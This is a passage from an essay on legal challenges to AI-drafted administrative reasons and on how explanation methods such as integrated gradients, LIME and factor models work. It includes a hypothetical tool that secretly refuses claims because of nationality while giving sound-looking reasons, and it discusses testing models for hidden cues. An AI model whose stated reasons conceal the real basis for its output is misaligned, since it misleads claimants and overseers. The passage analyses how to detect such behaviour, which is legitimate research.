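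*Chenery* is an obstacle for an agency that asks a chatbot to write better reasons after a claimant has sued. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020), the Court refused to rely on reasons that a new secretary gave nine months after her predecessor's decision, and treated most of them as after-the-fact rationalisation. She could have made a new decision but chose not to. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, in dissent, read the rule more narrowly. According to Bernstein on the administrative-law blog Notice & Comment, he thought it required only that courts judge an agency by its official explanations.

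*Chenery* does not, however, rule out reasons that a tool drafted before the official signed the decision, because they are in the record and the agency has invoked them. *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) raised the question of whether the stated reasons must also be the real ones. The Secretary of Commerce wanted the 2020 census to ask about citizenship. He said that the Justice Department had requested the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters.

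But the agency's own documents showed that the Secretary had begun working towards adding the question about a week after taking office, and they gave no sign that he had voting rights in mind. His policy director, who did not know why the Secretary wanted the question, saw it as his job to "find the best rationale". He first approached two other offices, neither of which enforces the Voting Rights Act. The Justice Department's civil-rights division showed interest only after the Secretary himself had contacted the Attorney General, and its letter of request drew heavily on contributions from Commerce staff.

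The Court held that the Secretary's choice was reasonable on the evidence and expressly declined to call the decision substantively invalid. It still sent the matter back because the only reason he had given appeared to be contrived, and the law requires "genuine justifications". This ruling is hard to reconcile with the view that only the quality of the reasons counts, as are Danish law's requirement that reasons be truthful and the "actually applied" standard in *Dun & Bradstreet*.

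A claimant facing an AI tool would still struggle to use the ruling. Courts normally look only at the agency's explanation and its record, and they inquire into an official's thinking only on a strong showing of bad faith. They will not reject a stated reason merely because the agency also had unstated ones. The challengers in the census case had more than 12,000 pages of internal documents, but Justice Clarence Thomas still objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an adequate rationale. A referee who honestly adopts a tool's reasons acts in good faith and leaves no such documents, so evidence of a mismatch would have to come from testing the tool.

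### Two tools and a change of nationality

Suppose a municipality tests two tools on the same 1,000 claims for lost earnings, and the law forbids it to consider nationality. In 960 claims, the statute clearly settles the outcome, and both tools get it right. The other 40 are so close that a court would uphold either outcome, and by chance all 40 come from foreign parents. Both tools recommend refusing all 40, in identical letters about the severity of the illness.

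Someone then changes the nationality in those 40 files to Danish and leaves everything else the same. Tool A still recommends refusing all of them. Tool B now recommends refusing 10 and approving 30, with 30 sound letters that now explain why the illness is serious.

No reader of the real files could tell the tools apart by the reasons they gave, and the tools would do equally well in the administrative Turing test. Yet Tool B recommended refusing 30 parents because they were foreign. If those parents appeal, they will argue about seizures, because the reasons they were given don't mention that they are foreign.

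Olsen and his co-authors could answer that discrimination is a separate legal wrong with its own remedies, so the letter need not deal with it. They do favour transparency to support general trust in AI, and they expect that analysing decisions in bulk would help uncover hidden bias. This division of work seems reasonable, but it means that a valid justification is enough only for the letter, and that someone other than its reader has to find out what produced the recommendations.

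In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar (2022) gives a philosophical argument for requiring that inquiry. Lazar argues that people who hold power over others must follow proper procedures and have the authority to act, and that the public must be able to tell whether they do. What Lazar calls a *mere justification* shows that an outcome was permissible, but not how the powerful reached it. Lazar compares a society that relies on opaque models to a person who makes every decision by horoscope. Even if things go well, that person is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands them.

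Like the change of nationality, Lazar's proposed test keeps the morally relevant features of a case constant and varies one that should not matter, such as race, to see whether the decision changes. He thinks agencies owe explanations mainly to the political community and can often meet this duty by showing that the whole system works properly. A municipality could therefore publish the results of such a test once, without adding technical detail to every letter. However, a tool that infers nationality from a surname or place of birth may pass the test if only the nationality field changes.

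Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, is more doubtful that people can have a right to explanation at all. Taylor starts from the idea that we explain an event, at least in part, by identifying *difference-makers*, factors without which the event would have turned out differently. Nationality was a difference-maker in 30 of Tool B's refusals. Sometimes, though, a person needs to know why a factor mattered. A lender might count a short loan history against an applicant because a long one indicates responsible borrowing, or only because a long one is associated with wealth, and the second basis is arguably less fair. Explaining why a factor mattered requires a reason in the human sense, which Taylor doubts an automated system can have. It is also uncertain whether anyone can reliably extract difference-makers from very complex systems. Taylor therefore recommends judging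 such systems by their outcomes.

I think this concedes too much. It may be impossible to find everything that made a difference inside a large model, but checking a single forbidden factor takes two runs per file. Outcomes alone would also mislead the municipality. Both tools refused every close claim, and all of those claims came from foreign parents, so an auditor who saw only outcomes would have to accuse both tools or clear both. In a more ordinary caseload, which would also include close claims from Danish parents, Tool B would approve many of those and refuse similar claims from foreign parents. An audit of outcomes would then have a good chance of catching it, even if the agency kept the tool secret.

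### Humans rationalise too

A prejudiced caseworker could also have refused the 40 claims and written a legally sound letter for each. Slosser and Olsen stress that people fit explanations to their decisions afterwards, whether or not the explanations are true, and that this weakness is one of the main reasons the law came to require reviewable reasons.

Sarid and Ben-Zvi accept that people give false reasons, sometimes without knowing it, but deny that this makes human reasoning inscrutable in general. We ordinarily trust people's accounts of why they acted, and courts can probe the doubtful ones. Lazar adds that an institution can show which procedure it followed, what evidence it used and whether it treated similar cases alike, without access to anyone's private thoughts.

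Human rationalisation is a better reason to test tools than to excuse them. A tester can give a tool the same file twice, changing only the nationality, and get a fresh decision each time, which isn't possible with a caseworker. Researchers do something similar when they plant a cue in a model's input and check whether its written reasons mention it. More is also at stake with a tool, because a bias in it affects every claim it handles, not just one caseworker's share. Lazar makes this point about COMPAS, the risk-assessment tool in the *Loomis* case, whose maker could influence decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by changing one instruction to its engineers.

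### Adopting the tool's reasons

The official who signs the letter may break the link between the tool's bias and the outcome. An adjudicator who examines a tool's reasons and accepts them makes them the reasons for the decision, much as a minister does with a civil servant's memo. *Virtual Insanity* (2019), a post on the blog Double Aspect, explains that Canadian courts already treat a staff report that a decision-maker adopts as the decision-maker's own reasons, but doubts that this rule could extend to machine learning. Today's tools produce text that looks like a staff report, which makes the extension more tempting.

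The reply holds for an official who reads the file, weighs the case for each outcome, and would have refused the claim even if the tool had recommended approval. In that case, nationality affected the recommendation but not the decision. The reply plainly fails for an official who signs without reading the file.

It can also fail when the official is honest and careful. Suppose she checks whether the reasons for each of Tool B's 40 refusals are legally sound, finds that they are, and signs all 40. Had the parents been Danish, the tool would have recommended approval in 30 of these cases for equally sound reasons, and she would have signed those approvals. Nationality has therefore determined 30 outcomes, even though she believes every word of the letters. Checking that a justification is valid gives no protection when valid justifications exist for both outcomes. The official has to compare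 the two outcomes, and experiments can measure how often people do that when given a recommendation.

Australian law comes close to requiring such a comparison. Pasquale discusses *Tickner v Chapman*, a case about developers' plans to build on land that First Nations women considered sacred. A statute required the minister to consider the representations people had made, but he relied on a summary. The court held that he had to apply his own mind to the representations and could not just adopt someone else's assessment of their worth. Pasquale accepts that a busy minister cannot read every appendix but would not let a machine handle the core arguments. American law puts more weight on the explanation itself, but Ascher and Lewis argue on Notice & Comment that agencies are also expected to arrive at their reasons by deliberating, and that approving an error-prone tool's output without explaining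 why would be unlawful.

Others emphasize who writes the reasons. According to an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026), a court's power to bind the parties depends on a justification that a human judge "has authored and can defend". De Oliveira also argues that statistical systems cannot supply such a justification because their outputs are correlations, not reasons specific to the case. This argument is weaker against a language model, whose letters discuss the specific child's seizures. Authorship is probably the wrong safeguard, since an official can write every word of a letter supporting an outcome that the tool chose.

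Administrative Law Matters' *You Couldn't Make it Up*, a comment on a 2026 Quebec judgment, is more open to AI-written reasons. It says generative AI could make an agency's reasons clearer and fuller than officials would manage alone, but raises the concern that a lazy decision-maker might let it make the decision too. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) goes further and suggests that requiring legally valid justifications could help control advanced AI systems when people can no longer supervise them directly. Tool B would meet that requirement in all 1,000 cases.

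Officials are more likely to judge a case independently if the agency has them record a provisional outcome before they open the recommendation. The administrative Turing test offers similar protection, because the official has to choose between outcomes whenever the caseworker's draft and the system's draft disagree. Its designers, though, emphasise that the official does not know which draft is the system's. Both arrangements take time that the tool was supposed to save. The law professor Adam Samaha, whom Pasquale cites, has argued that rubber-stamping can be defensible when officials have too many cases and the recommendations are good enough. An agency that accepts rubber-stamping may well decide more claims correctly, but it can no longer treat the official's signature as evidence that nationality made no difference.

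## How does highlighting influential text work?

An official who suspects that nationality swayed a recommendation could ask the tool to highlight the text that influenced it. Most highlighting methods score each word or passage in the file for its influence on the model's output, and the tool then highlights those with the highest scores. The methods define influence differently, so two of them can highlight different words in the same file for the same model.

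### How the methods choose words

The tool in the domain-name case recommended transfer with probability 0.90. Suppose that only four phrases in Tarnwick's complaint affect this number: the law firm's name (F), "contains the mark" (C), "offered to sell" (O) and "$9,000" (P). Each letter equals 1 if the phrase is in the complaint and 0 if it isn't, and the model computes:

probability of transfer = 0.30 + 0.35F + 0.05C + 0.02O + 0.18(O + P − OP)

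The expression in brackets equals 1 if the complaint contains the offer, the price or both. Either phrase therefore adds the 0.18, and the other then adds almost nothing, so the two are near-duplicates for this model. Nobody can write down such a formula for a real language model, so developers need methods to estimate each phrase's influence from the model's inputs and outputs or from its internal signals.

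The simplest method deletes one passage at a time and runs the model again:

influence of a passage = probability with the full text − probability without the passage

Deleting the law firm's name lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.55, so the name scores 0.35. "Contains the mark" scores 0.05 and "offered to sell" scores 0.02. "$9,000" scores zero because the offer remains in the text when only the price is deleted. Deleting the offer and the price together lowers the probability by 0.20, although their separate scores add up to only 0.02. Testing pairs of passages would reveal this overlap, but a file of 40 paragraphs has 780 pairs.

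LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) deletes many random combinations of words instead. It records the model's output for each altered copy, then fits a simple formula to the results, usually a weighted sum in which each word's weight is its score. Tarnwick's four phrases allow 16 copies, and a fit that counts them all equally gives the offer a score of 0.11 and the price 0.09. LIME normally gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, which moves its scores towards those from single deletions. A 1,200-word complaint has too many possible copies to test them all, so LIME tests a sample, and its scores may change from one run to the next.

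Integrated gradients works inside the model. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). It starts from a neutral baseline, often a row of blank filler tokens, and turns this gradually into the real text. At each step it measures the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as a word becomes slightly more present. The score for word *i* is:

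(xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + t(x − b))/∂xᵢ dt

Here f is the model's output, x is the text in numerical form, b is the baseline, and t runs from 0 (all baseline) to 1 (all text). A computer approximates the integral by adding up gradients at a limited number of steps. The inventors found that using 20 to 300 steps gave a result within 5% of the exact value, according to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019).

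For the price in Tarnwick's complaint, the gradient is 0.18(1 − O). It falls from 0.18 to zero as O, the value for the offer, rises from 0 to 1. Its average, 0.09, is the price's score. The offer gets the other 0.09 plus its own 0.02, for a score of 0.11. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains that the scores always add up to the difference between the output for the text and the output for the baseline, which here is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60.

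The scores depend heavily on the choice of baseline, and there is no settled way to choose one. If the baseline were the same complaint with another law firm's name, the firm's name would score 0.35 and everything else zero, because only the name would differ between the two.

Some tools highlight words by their attention weights, which a transformer (the usual design for a language model) computes anyway. At each stage, the model updates its representation of a word by taking a weighted average of information from the words around it, using positive weights that add up to one. A large weight shows that the model used information from a word at that stage, but not what later stages did with that information. The formula for Tarnwick's complaint doesn't determine the attention weights, since two models could both compute it with different weights.

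*Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) found that integrated gradients highlighted words such as "wonderful" and "engaging" in film reviews, while a method that follows attention through the model's layers often highlighted punctuation and structural markers. Readers will find the first set of highlights more plausible, but that doesn't make it more faithful to how the model works, because a model may use punctuation.

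A learned mask looks for a whole set of words at once. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, describe a method called MaRC that gives every word a value between 0 (replace it with filler) and 1 (keep it). MaRC then adjusts these values in small steps to make the following sum as low as possible:

−log p(kept text) + log p(removed text) + size penalty + scatter penalty

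In this sum, p is the probability that the model gives to its recommendation when it receives only that text. The first two terms favour a selection that produces the same recommendation when the remaining text does not. The size penalty keeps the selection short, and the scatter penalty favours unbroken runs of words. Brinner and Zarrieß wanted runs because a word's meaning depends on its neighbours. "Good" means something else after "not", so a reader needs to see the preceding word even when it isn't "not".

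If MaRC kept Tarnwick's offer but removed the price, the removed text would still receive the 0.18. The second term therefore favours keeping both phrases, even though deleting phrases one at a time ranks them last.

### Two sets of marks for one complaint

The scores for Tarnwick's complaint are:

| Phrase | Deleting one phrase at a time | Integrated gradients, blank baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Law firm's name | 0.35 | 0.35 |
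| "contains the mark" | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| "offered to sell" | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| "$9,000" | 0.00 | 0.09 |

If the tool highlights the top two phrases, deletion highlights the law firm and "contains the mark", while integrated gradients highlights the law firm and "offered to sell". The first result draws a panellist's attention to the question of similarity, and the second to bad faith. Neither result is wrong, because deletion measures the effect of removing one phrase and keeping everything else, whereas integrated gradients divides the total effect among all the phrases.

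Disagreement of this kind is common. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of six methods on four benchmarks, in which the median correlation between the methods' rankings was below 0.5. It argues that much of this disagreement is unsurprising because the methods compute different quantities. Anyone comparing two methods should check that they explain the same output, score the same units of text and use the same baseline before blaming either one.

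Some disagreement between methods comes from flaws in the methods themselves. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained models on random sequences of 20 tokens, such as full stops and commas, with random labels. Because there was nothing to learn, no position or punctuation mark should have been consistently more important over thousands of sequences. Yet on one of the models, a basic gradient method strongly favoured the start of the sequence, and integrated gradients favoured full stops over commas. Part of such a preference may come from the model, but then both methods should show it. A panellist could therefore see a highlight on the opening line of a complaint, where the law firm's name is, simply because the method favours openings.

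Replacing the model can also change which text is highlighted. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared models on 24 datasets and found that models with identical predictions could assign importance to quite different features. These disagreements were mostly between models of different types. An agency that switches to an equally accurate tool may therefore give claimants different explanations for the same outcomes.

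Courts that rent a commercial language model may not be able to use attention weights or gradients, because these require access to the model's internals, which the supplier may not grant. Deletion and LIME only require running the model many times. All these methods explain a single number, but a draft ruling is a long text, so someone has to choose which number to explain, such as the probability that the draft says "granted" rather than "denied". Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, notes that researchers have recently adapted the methods to models that generate text and to outputs of several words.

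### Words, sentences or paragraphs

A single highlighted word is often useless to a lawyer because it lacks context. "Licensee" could come from a complaint that says someone is a licensee or from one that says he isn't. Short phrases can be just as bad. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026), the highlights shown to a lawyer included "stated that, based". A full sentence is easier to read but can still depend on the one before it, as "He refused" does.

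Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2021), in *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization*, highlighted whole paragraphs. They used cases from the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. The Court sets out the facts in short numbered paragraphs, each usually about one event, and refers back to them by number in its reasoning. A lawyer can therefore read a highlighted paragraph on its own, cite it, and check whether the Court relied on it.

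Their system predicts which articles the applicant accused the state of violating, not how the Court ruled. Like the film-review systems that Jacovi and Goldberg studied, it first selects text and then predicts from that text alone. Training penalizes the system for wrong predictions and for selecting too many paragraphs.

In *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023) found that some rules for choosing words don't suit paragraphs. Rewarding the selection of consecutive paragraphs did not help, probably because each paragraph already makes sense alone and the important events may lie far apart in the chronology. They added a rule called *singularity*, which requires the chosen paragraphs to support the prediction better than a random selection of the same size. A legal expert also marked the relevant paragraphs in 50 cases, and the match with the model's choices was fairly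 limited.

Xu and colleagues also warn that comparing highlights by paragraph may overstate how closely a model agrees with lawyers. In their own sample from the Court, a case averaged 2,764 words in 40 paragraphs, or about 70 words each. Suppose one paragraph gives the date of an arrest and describes the injury that followed. If the model reacted to the date and a lawyer cared about the injury, both would mark the paragraph, and the comparison would count this as agreement.

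### Do highlights match the paragraphs that judges cite?

Because the Court cites facts by paragraph number, researchers can compare highlights with judges' citations without paying a lawyer to read every case. Staliūnaitė, Valvoda and Satoh (2024), in *Comparative Study of Explainability Methods for Legal Outcome Prediction*, did this with LEGAL-BERT, a small language model from 2020 that had learned from legal text. They trained it further on a collection of about 11,000 of the Court's cases. For each article of the Convention, the model had to choose one of three outcomes:

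- positive, if the applicant claimed a violation and the Court found one;
- negative, if the applicant claimed a violation and the Court did not find one;
- null, if the applicant did not claim a violation of that article.

Researchers more often use two outcomes, violation or no violation, which puts failed claims in the same category as claims that nobody made. The model recognised only 87 of the 842 failed claims in the test set and labelled 580 as claims that the applicant had never made. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its predictions for an outcome that are right with the share of true instances it finds, was 17 out of 100 for failed claims, compared with 78 for successful claims and 96 for claims never made.

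The researchers scored every paragraph in two ways. First, they ran integrated gradients and added up the word scores within each paragraph. Second, they used *contrastive explanations*, which look for text that separates the predicted outcome from a chosen alternative, such as "claimed but not violated" rather than "violated". They masked one paragraph at a time and measured how the model's internal representation changed along the direction that distinguishes the two outcomes.

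They then compared the scores with the paragraphs that the judgment cited, which they could match automatically in 2,770 cases. A rank correlation of 1 means that two orderings are the same, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The correlations ranged from 0.003 to 0.094 in absolute value, and some were negative. Random scores sometimes did better than integrated gradients, reaching 0.045 for failed claims compared with 0.018. The correlations were similarly weak for a model that can read longer texts and for a version of the task with two outcomes.

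One case in the study concerned a Slovenian father who complained about proceedings over access to his daughter. The Court rejected his claim under Article 6 (fair trial), as the model predicted. The contrastive method's top-ranked paragraph says that a court had dismissed one of his requests because he had not submitted the required documents. The judgment also cited this paragraph, which supports the outcome. But the second-ranked paragraph says that the mother refused to cooperate with supervised meetings, which helps the father's claim. The top-ranked paragraph under integrated gradients describes how pleased the daughter was to see him, which also helps his claim, so these highlights would puzzle a lawyer who received them as reasons for rejecting it.

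The third method, *concept erasure*, tests whether the model's predictions depend on a legal concept. It alters the model's internal representation of a case so that a simple classifier can no longer detect the concept. If the predictions depend on the concept, they should get worse. The researchers erased 27 concepts one at a time, including the presumption of innocence and unreasonable delay. The F1 score fell by at most 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, a change they found statistically insignificant, and in some cases it rose.

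The fall of 0.26, which would be large for a concept that supposedly doesn't matter, appears to compare a score of 0.39 for failed claims in one collection of cases with a score of 0.13 in another. Within the collection that the 0.39 seems to come from, the largest fall was 0.16. Judging by the published accuracies, the two test sets held only about 22 and 32 cases, so a real effect could easily have been missed. The classifier also often failed to find the concept even before the erasure, which means there was little to erase. This would be expected if the model had never represented these concepts, but the classifier may also have had too few examples to learn from.

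Staliūnaitė and colleagues conclude that such models are not reliably grounded in legal reasoning. The results support this for the models they tested, especially the failure on rejected claims, which can be seen without a highlighting method. These models are small by current standards, and a tool built on a large commercial model may use the cited facts much more. Newer work hasn't settled this. In 2026, Namazov and colleagues again found that highlights differed from lawyers' reasons, but they also used LEGAL-BERT.

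The correlations cannot show whether the highlighting methods work. The correlation would be low if the model did not use the cited paragraphs and the method reported this correctly, but also if the model used them and the method missed them. In the domain-name case, a highlight on the law firm's name would match no panel's reasons, yet it would be the most faithful highlight in the complaint. The citations are also an imperfect standard, since a judgment may cite one paragraph only to recount the procedure and may rely on another without giving its number.

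### Lawyers mark different passages

Lawyers don't agree on what to highlight either. Xu and colleagues gave two experts in human-rights law the facts of 40 cases and told them which articles each applicant had invoked. For each of the 76 resulting pairs of case and article, the experts predicted the outcome and highlighted the text they thought made that outcome more likely.

The researchers measured agreement word by word with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

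kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance matters because each expert left most of the text unmarked. One expert highlighted an average of 485 words per pair and the other 373, so they would agree on about 74% of words even if they marked them at random. The mean kappa was 0.24, and individual pairs ranged from −0.03 to 0.56. With highlights of average length, a kappa of 0.24 means that the first expert also marked roughly 40% of the words the second expert marked.

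Much of the disagreement came from uncertainty about the legal question. Article 6 has many parts, and the experts knew that the applicant had invoked it but not which part was at issue. Mean kappa was 0.15 for the Article 6 pairs and 0.26 for the rest. It was only 0.09 for side claims that the Court's database had left out, compared with 0.28 for other claims. Agreement also fell as the facts got longer. Experts would probably agree more if they knew exactly which rule the applicant relied on, as an adjudicator in a live case usually does.

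Xu and colleagues were also surprised to find that the experts' marks overlapped more when the experts predicted different outcomes. The experts said they might have chosen the same facts but interpreted them differently. This finding calls for some caution because the paper seems to define the variable as recording matching predictions rather than different ones.

The researchers then used integrated gradients to highlight the text that influenced six models in the same cases. Agreement between a model and an expert, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.09 to 0.12. Giving the models the text of the article raised their F1 score for predicting violations from about 66 to 74 but hardly changed their agreement with the experts.

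These figures are low, but they should be compared with 0.24 rather than 1, because a model that copied the first expert's marks exactly would average only 0.24 against the second expert. A mismatch with one lawyer is therefore weak evidence that a highlight is legally unreasonable. All six models still agreed with the experts much less than the two experts agreed with each other. This suggests a real gap, although two experts are too few to estimate its size.

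Lawyers seem to agree more when they judge highlights that someone else has made. While developing their guidelines, Namazov and colleagues asked four legal experts whether individual snippets from five cases supported the outcome. The experts' agreement, on a similar chance-corrected scale, was 0.73 for snippets from MaRC and 0.53 for those from another method. But they rejected nearly all of the snippets, including 146 of MaRC's 159, and agreeing that a snippet doesn't support the outcome is easier than agreeing on which facts decide a case.

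Developers can also train a system to find the passages that courts rely on. COLIEE, a competition in legal text processing, has a pilot task in which teams predict the outcome of tort cases and extract the rationale. The best teams in 2026 reached 72.7% accuracy on outcomes and an F1 score of 68.2% on rationales, according to *NOWJ@COLIEE 2026* (2026). This training makes highlights look more like legal reasons, but it doesn't ensure that the system used the extracted passages to predict the outcome.

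### What a highlight leaves out

A highlight does not state the rule that makes the marked text relevant. Two lawyers can mark the same sentence for different reasons. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that even experts' marks show the evidence for an outcome but not how the evidence leads to it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan concede that their work on integrated gradients does not address interactions between inputs or the logic the network uses.

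Most highlights also don't show whether the text counted for or against the model's output. Many methods compute this, giving positive scores to text that pushed the model towards its output and negative scores to text that pushed it away. A tool that marks all influential text in yellow loses this distinction, which a second colour would restore. Even then, the colours would show how the text moved the model, which may be the opposite of how it should count in law. If the model treated the daughter's pleasure at seeing her father as a reason to reject his claim, a faithful highlight would mark that paragraph as supporting rejection, and a lawyer would have to notice the error.

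Finally, no method can mark a fact that is missing from the file. The email in which Tarnwick asked the holder to name a price is not in the complaint, so it has no score. Legal conditions often depend on something that did not happen, such as a notice that an agency never sent, and the file may not mention it. An adjudicator can add a missing fact and rerun the tool to see whether the recommendation changes, but only if they know what is missing.

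## How does presenting supporting evidence work?

Supporting evidence can supply what a highlight leaves out, such as the rule that treats an offer to sell a domain name as a sign of bad faith. Some tools find this evidence by looking for factors, which are fact patterns that favour one side. Others search past decisions or have a language model cite authorities. One proposed design sets out the evidence for each outcome without recommending any. How much the evidence reveals about a recommendation depends on whether it helped produce the recommendation or was added by a separate process.

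### Arguing from factors

Lawyers often treat cases as similar even when their facts look nothing alike. In one famous line of cases, a scaffold, an elevator, a coffee urn and a bottle of aerated water all counted as relevantly similar to a car because each was dangerous in a way nobody could see. Bench-Capon's *HYPO'S Legacy* uses this example to explain why early researchers did not compare the bare facts of cases.

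In the 1980s, Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley built HYPO, the program that set the pattern for this work. It covers American disputes over stolen trade secrets and compares them on 13 *dimensions*. A typical dimension runs from wholly favouring the owner of the secret to wholly favouring the defendant. For example, an owner who disclosed the secret to outsiders has a weaker claim than one who told nobody.

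HYPO had only 33 past cases, far too few for statistics, so it constructs arguments instead. It does this in three steps:

1. For one side, it cites the most similar case that this side won.
2. For the other side, it points out differences between that case and the new one, and cites cases at least as similar that went the other way.
3. For the first side again, it answers these points, for instance by citing a case in which a party with the same weakness still won.

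Bench-Capon illustrates the steps with *USM Corp v Marson Fastener*, a dispute about the manufacture of rivets. HYPO cites *Space Aero v Darling* on behalf of USM, the owner of the secret. It then generates the defendant's reply that USM, unlike the owner in *Space Aero*, had disclosed secrets to outsiders, and cites two cases that owners lost.

HYPO ranks one past case as more similar to a new dispute than another only if it shares with the dispute every dimension that the other case does, plus at least one more. *Space Aero* shares three dimensions with *USM*, and one of the cases cited against it shares two. HYPO ranks neither above the other, because the three dimensions do not include both of those two. Counting shared dimensions would have put *Space Aero* ahead, but would have assumed that all dimensions matter equally.

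Ashley and Vincent Aleven later simplified dimensions into factors in CATO, a program that taught students to argue from cases. A factor is either present or absent and favours one side. CATO has 26 factors, grouped under five broader legal issues. Factors make cases easier to describe but lose differences of degree, so the same factor might apply whether an owner told the secret to one outsider or to a hundred.

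Both programs' arguments are faithful in a way that a neural network's highlights are not, because each program builds its argument from the factors or dimensions it displays. But people had to read every case and enter them by hand, which is impractical for an agency with thousands of claims.

### From text to factors to outcome

Branting proposes to automate the reading of cases with two models. The first finds factors in a case's text, and the second predicts the outcome from those factors alone. *Scalable and explainable legal prediction* (Branting, Pfeifer and colleagues, 2021) uses SCALE, a system for domain-name disputes, to show how developers can build the first model without paying lawyers to label thousands of decisions.

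They began with 25 decisions published by the World Intellectual Property Organization, the UN agency that administers many of these disputes. Two annotators without legal training labelled statements in the panels' reasoning in up to three layers. The first layer is the statement's role, such as a party's contention or a factual finding, the second is the legal condition it bears on, and the third is the factor. For example, one panel remarked that a domain name reproduced the TURBOFIRE trademark with a dash in the middle. The annotators labelled the remark's role as a factual finding, its legal condition as confusing similarity, and its factor as an irrelevant difference.

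On six decisions that both annotators labelled, their chance-corrected agreement was 0.75 for roles, 0.80 for legal conditions and 0.68 for factors. This fairly high agreement suggests that the task does not require a lawyer.

The developers then extended the labels from these 25 decisions to a collection of about 16,000. Software converted each of 2.64 million sentences into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then grouped similar sentences into 512 clusters. For each label, it found the 10,000 sentences closest to the annotators' examples and applied the label to every cluster that contained any of those 10,000.

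This shortcut can miss negation, which matters in law. The software represents a sentence by averaging the numbers for its words, so adding "not" hardly changes the result. "The holder offered to sell the name" and "the holder has not offered to sell the name" could end up in the same cluster. To reduce this problem, the annotators also recorded whether each statement was positive or negative, and 173 of their 890 annotations were negative.

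An early test measured how well the spread labels alone could reproduce the decisions' outcomes. The system identified 73% of the failed complaints, but only 30% of the complaints it classified as failed had actually failed. Complainants usually win, so always answering "transfer" would have been right in 91% of cases, while the system was right in about 83%. Its F1 score on successful complaints was 0.90. Branting, Pfeifer and colleagues report 0.97 for a classifier that used short word sequences from the panels' findings. The two tests used different selections of text, but the gap suggests that readable labels can lose some information about the outcome.

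Both tests used written decisions, in which the panel has already explained its findings. A tool that assists a panel has to find the same factors in the parties' submissions. To do this, SCALE has a separate model for each of 46 factors, which Branting calls factual features. One model, for example, detects statements that the domain name contains the whole trademark. The policy's rules then connect the factors to the conditions that the complainant must prove.

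In Tarnwick's case, such a tool could list the factors it found under each condition and show the panellist some passages from past cases in which each factor was clearly present or absent. If the complaint had omitted the holder's interest in the name, the tool could identify this as the missing condition.

Branting gives a second example from American veterans' benefits. A claimant must establish four elements: military service, an injury connected with that service, a current disability, and a causal link between the injury and the disability. If a tool finds evidence of the first three in a veteran's file but not of the causal link, the veteran knows to ask a doctor whether the old injury caused the current disability. The veteran would probably not have learned this from a list of influential words.

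Because all four elements are necessary, small errors add up. If the tool judged each one correctly 95% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all four right in only about 81% of files (0.95⁴). However, an adjudicator can check the elements one at a time.

The two-stage design lets anyone read the second step and see which factors produced the outcome. The rest of the file can affect the outcome only by changing a factor. No factor records the name of Tarnwick's law firm, so the second model cannot give it any weight.

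The first step is still opaque, though, and the firm's name can affect its result. Suppose a complaint says only that the holder's website "invited enquiries". The model that looks for offers to sell gives this complaint a score of 0.62, but only 0.41 if it names a different firm. If the tool counts a factor as present above 0.5, it counts an offer to sell here only because of the firm's name. The explanation then includes the claim that the holder made such an offer. A panellist who checks the complaint can see that this is doubtful, but not that the firm's name was responsible.

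If a complaint contains an obvious offer, the factor will be present whichever firm wrote it, so the problem only affects borderline facts. If the first model passed on its scores instead of a yes or no, the firm's name could shift the result slightly in every case.

The whole design depends on the first step. Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon report in *Annotating Legal Cases from the European Court of Human Rights* that the legal model in an early system of this type was over 90% accurate when people assigned the factors by hand, but less than 70% accurate when software did. Language models have improved greatly since then, and the three researchers now use one to find factors in fair-trial cases, then apply a hand-built model of the law to the result.

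These systems still need people to supply training labels. Mumford and colleagues asked 27 final-year law students to label the section of each judgment in which the Court explains its legal reasoning, using the 23 elements of their legal model. Agreement corrected for chance was 0.57. When 41 students predicted outcomes from the facts alone, agreement was only about 0.25, with or without the legal model to guide them. The two tasks are different, but people probably find it easier to agree on the factors in a case after a court has said which ones it found. Mumford and colleagues also caution that they had no reference labels from legal experts to check the students' labels against.

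### Similar cases and influential cases

Valvoda and Cotterell (2024) argue in *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models* that past cases explain a prediction better than highlighted words do. Judges justify decisions by relating the facts to earlier decisions, and there is no accepted legal theory of how an individual word or sentence affects an outcome. A tool can choose which cases to show based on their similarity to the new case or their influence on the model.

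A similarity search converts each decision into a list of numbers, as SCALE does with sentences, and returns the decisions closest to the new case. The search can run without the model that made the recommendation, in which case it would return the same cases even if that model had recommended the opposite. Similar wording also doesn't guarantee legal similarity, and a search based on a case about a defective car might miss a legally similar case about a coffee urn.

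Influence is about what the model learned from. The most direct way to measure how much a training case affected a prediction is to remove that case, train the model again and compare the results. With more than 8,000 training cases, Valvoda and Cotterell would have had to repeat the training more than 8,000 times. They used an approximation called an *influence function* instead:

influence of z on z′ = −∇ℓ(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

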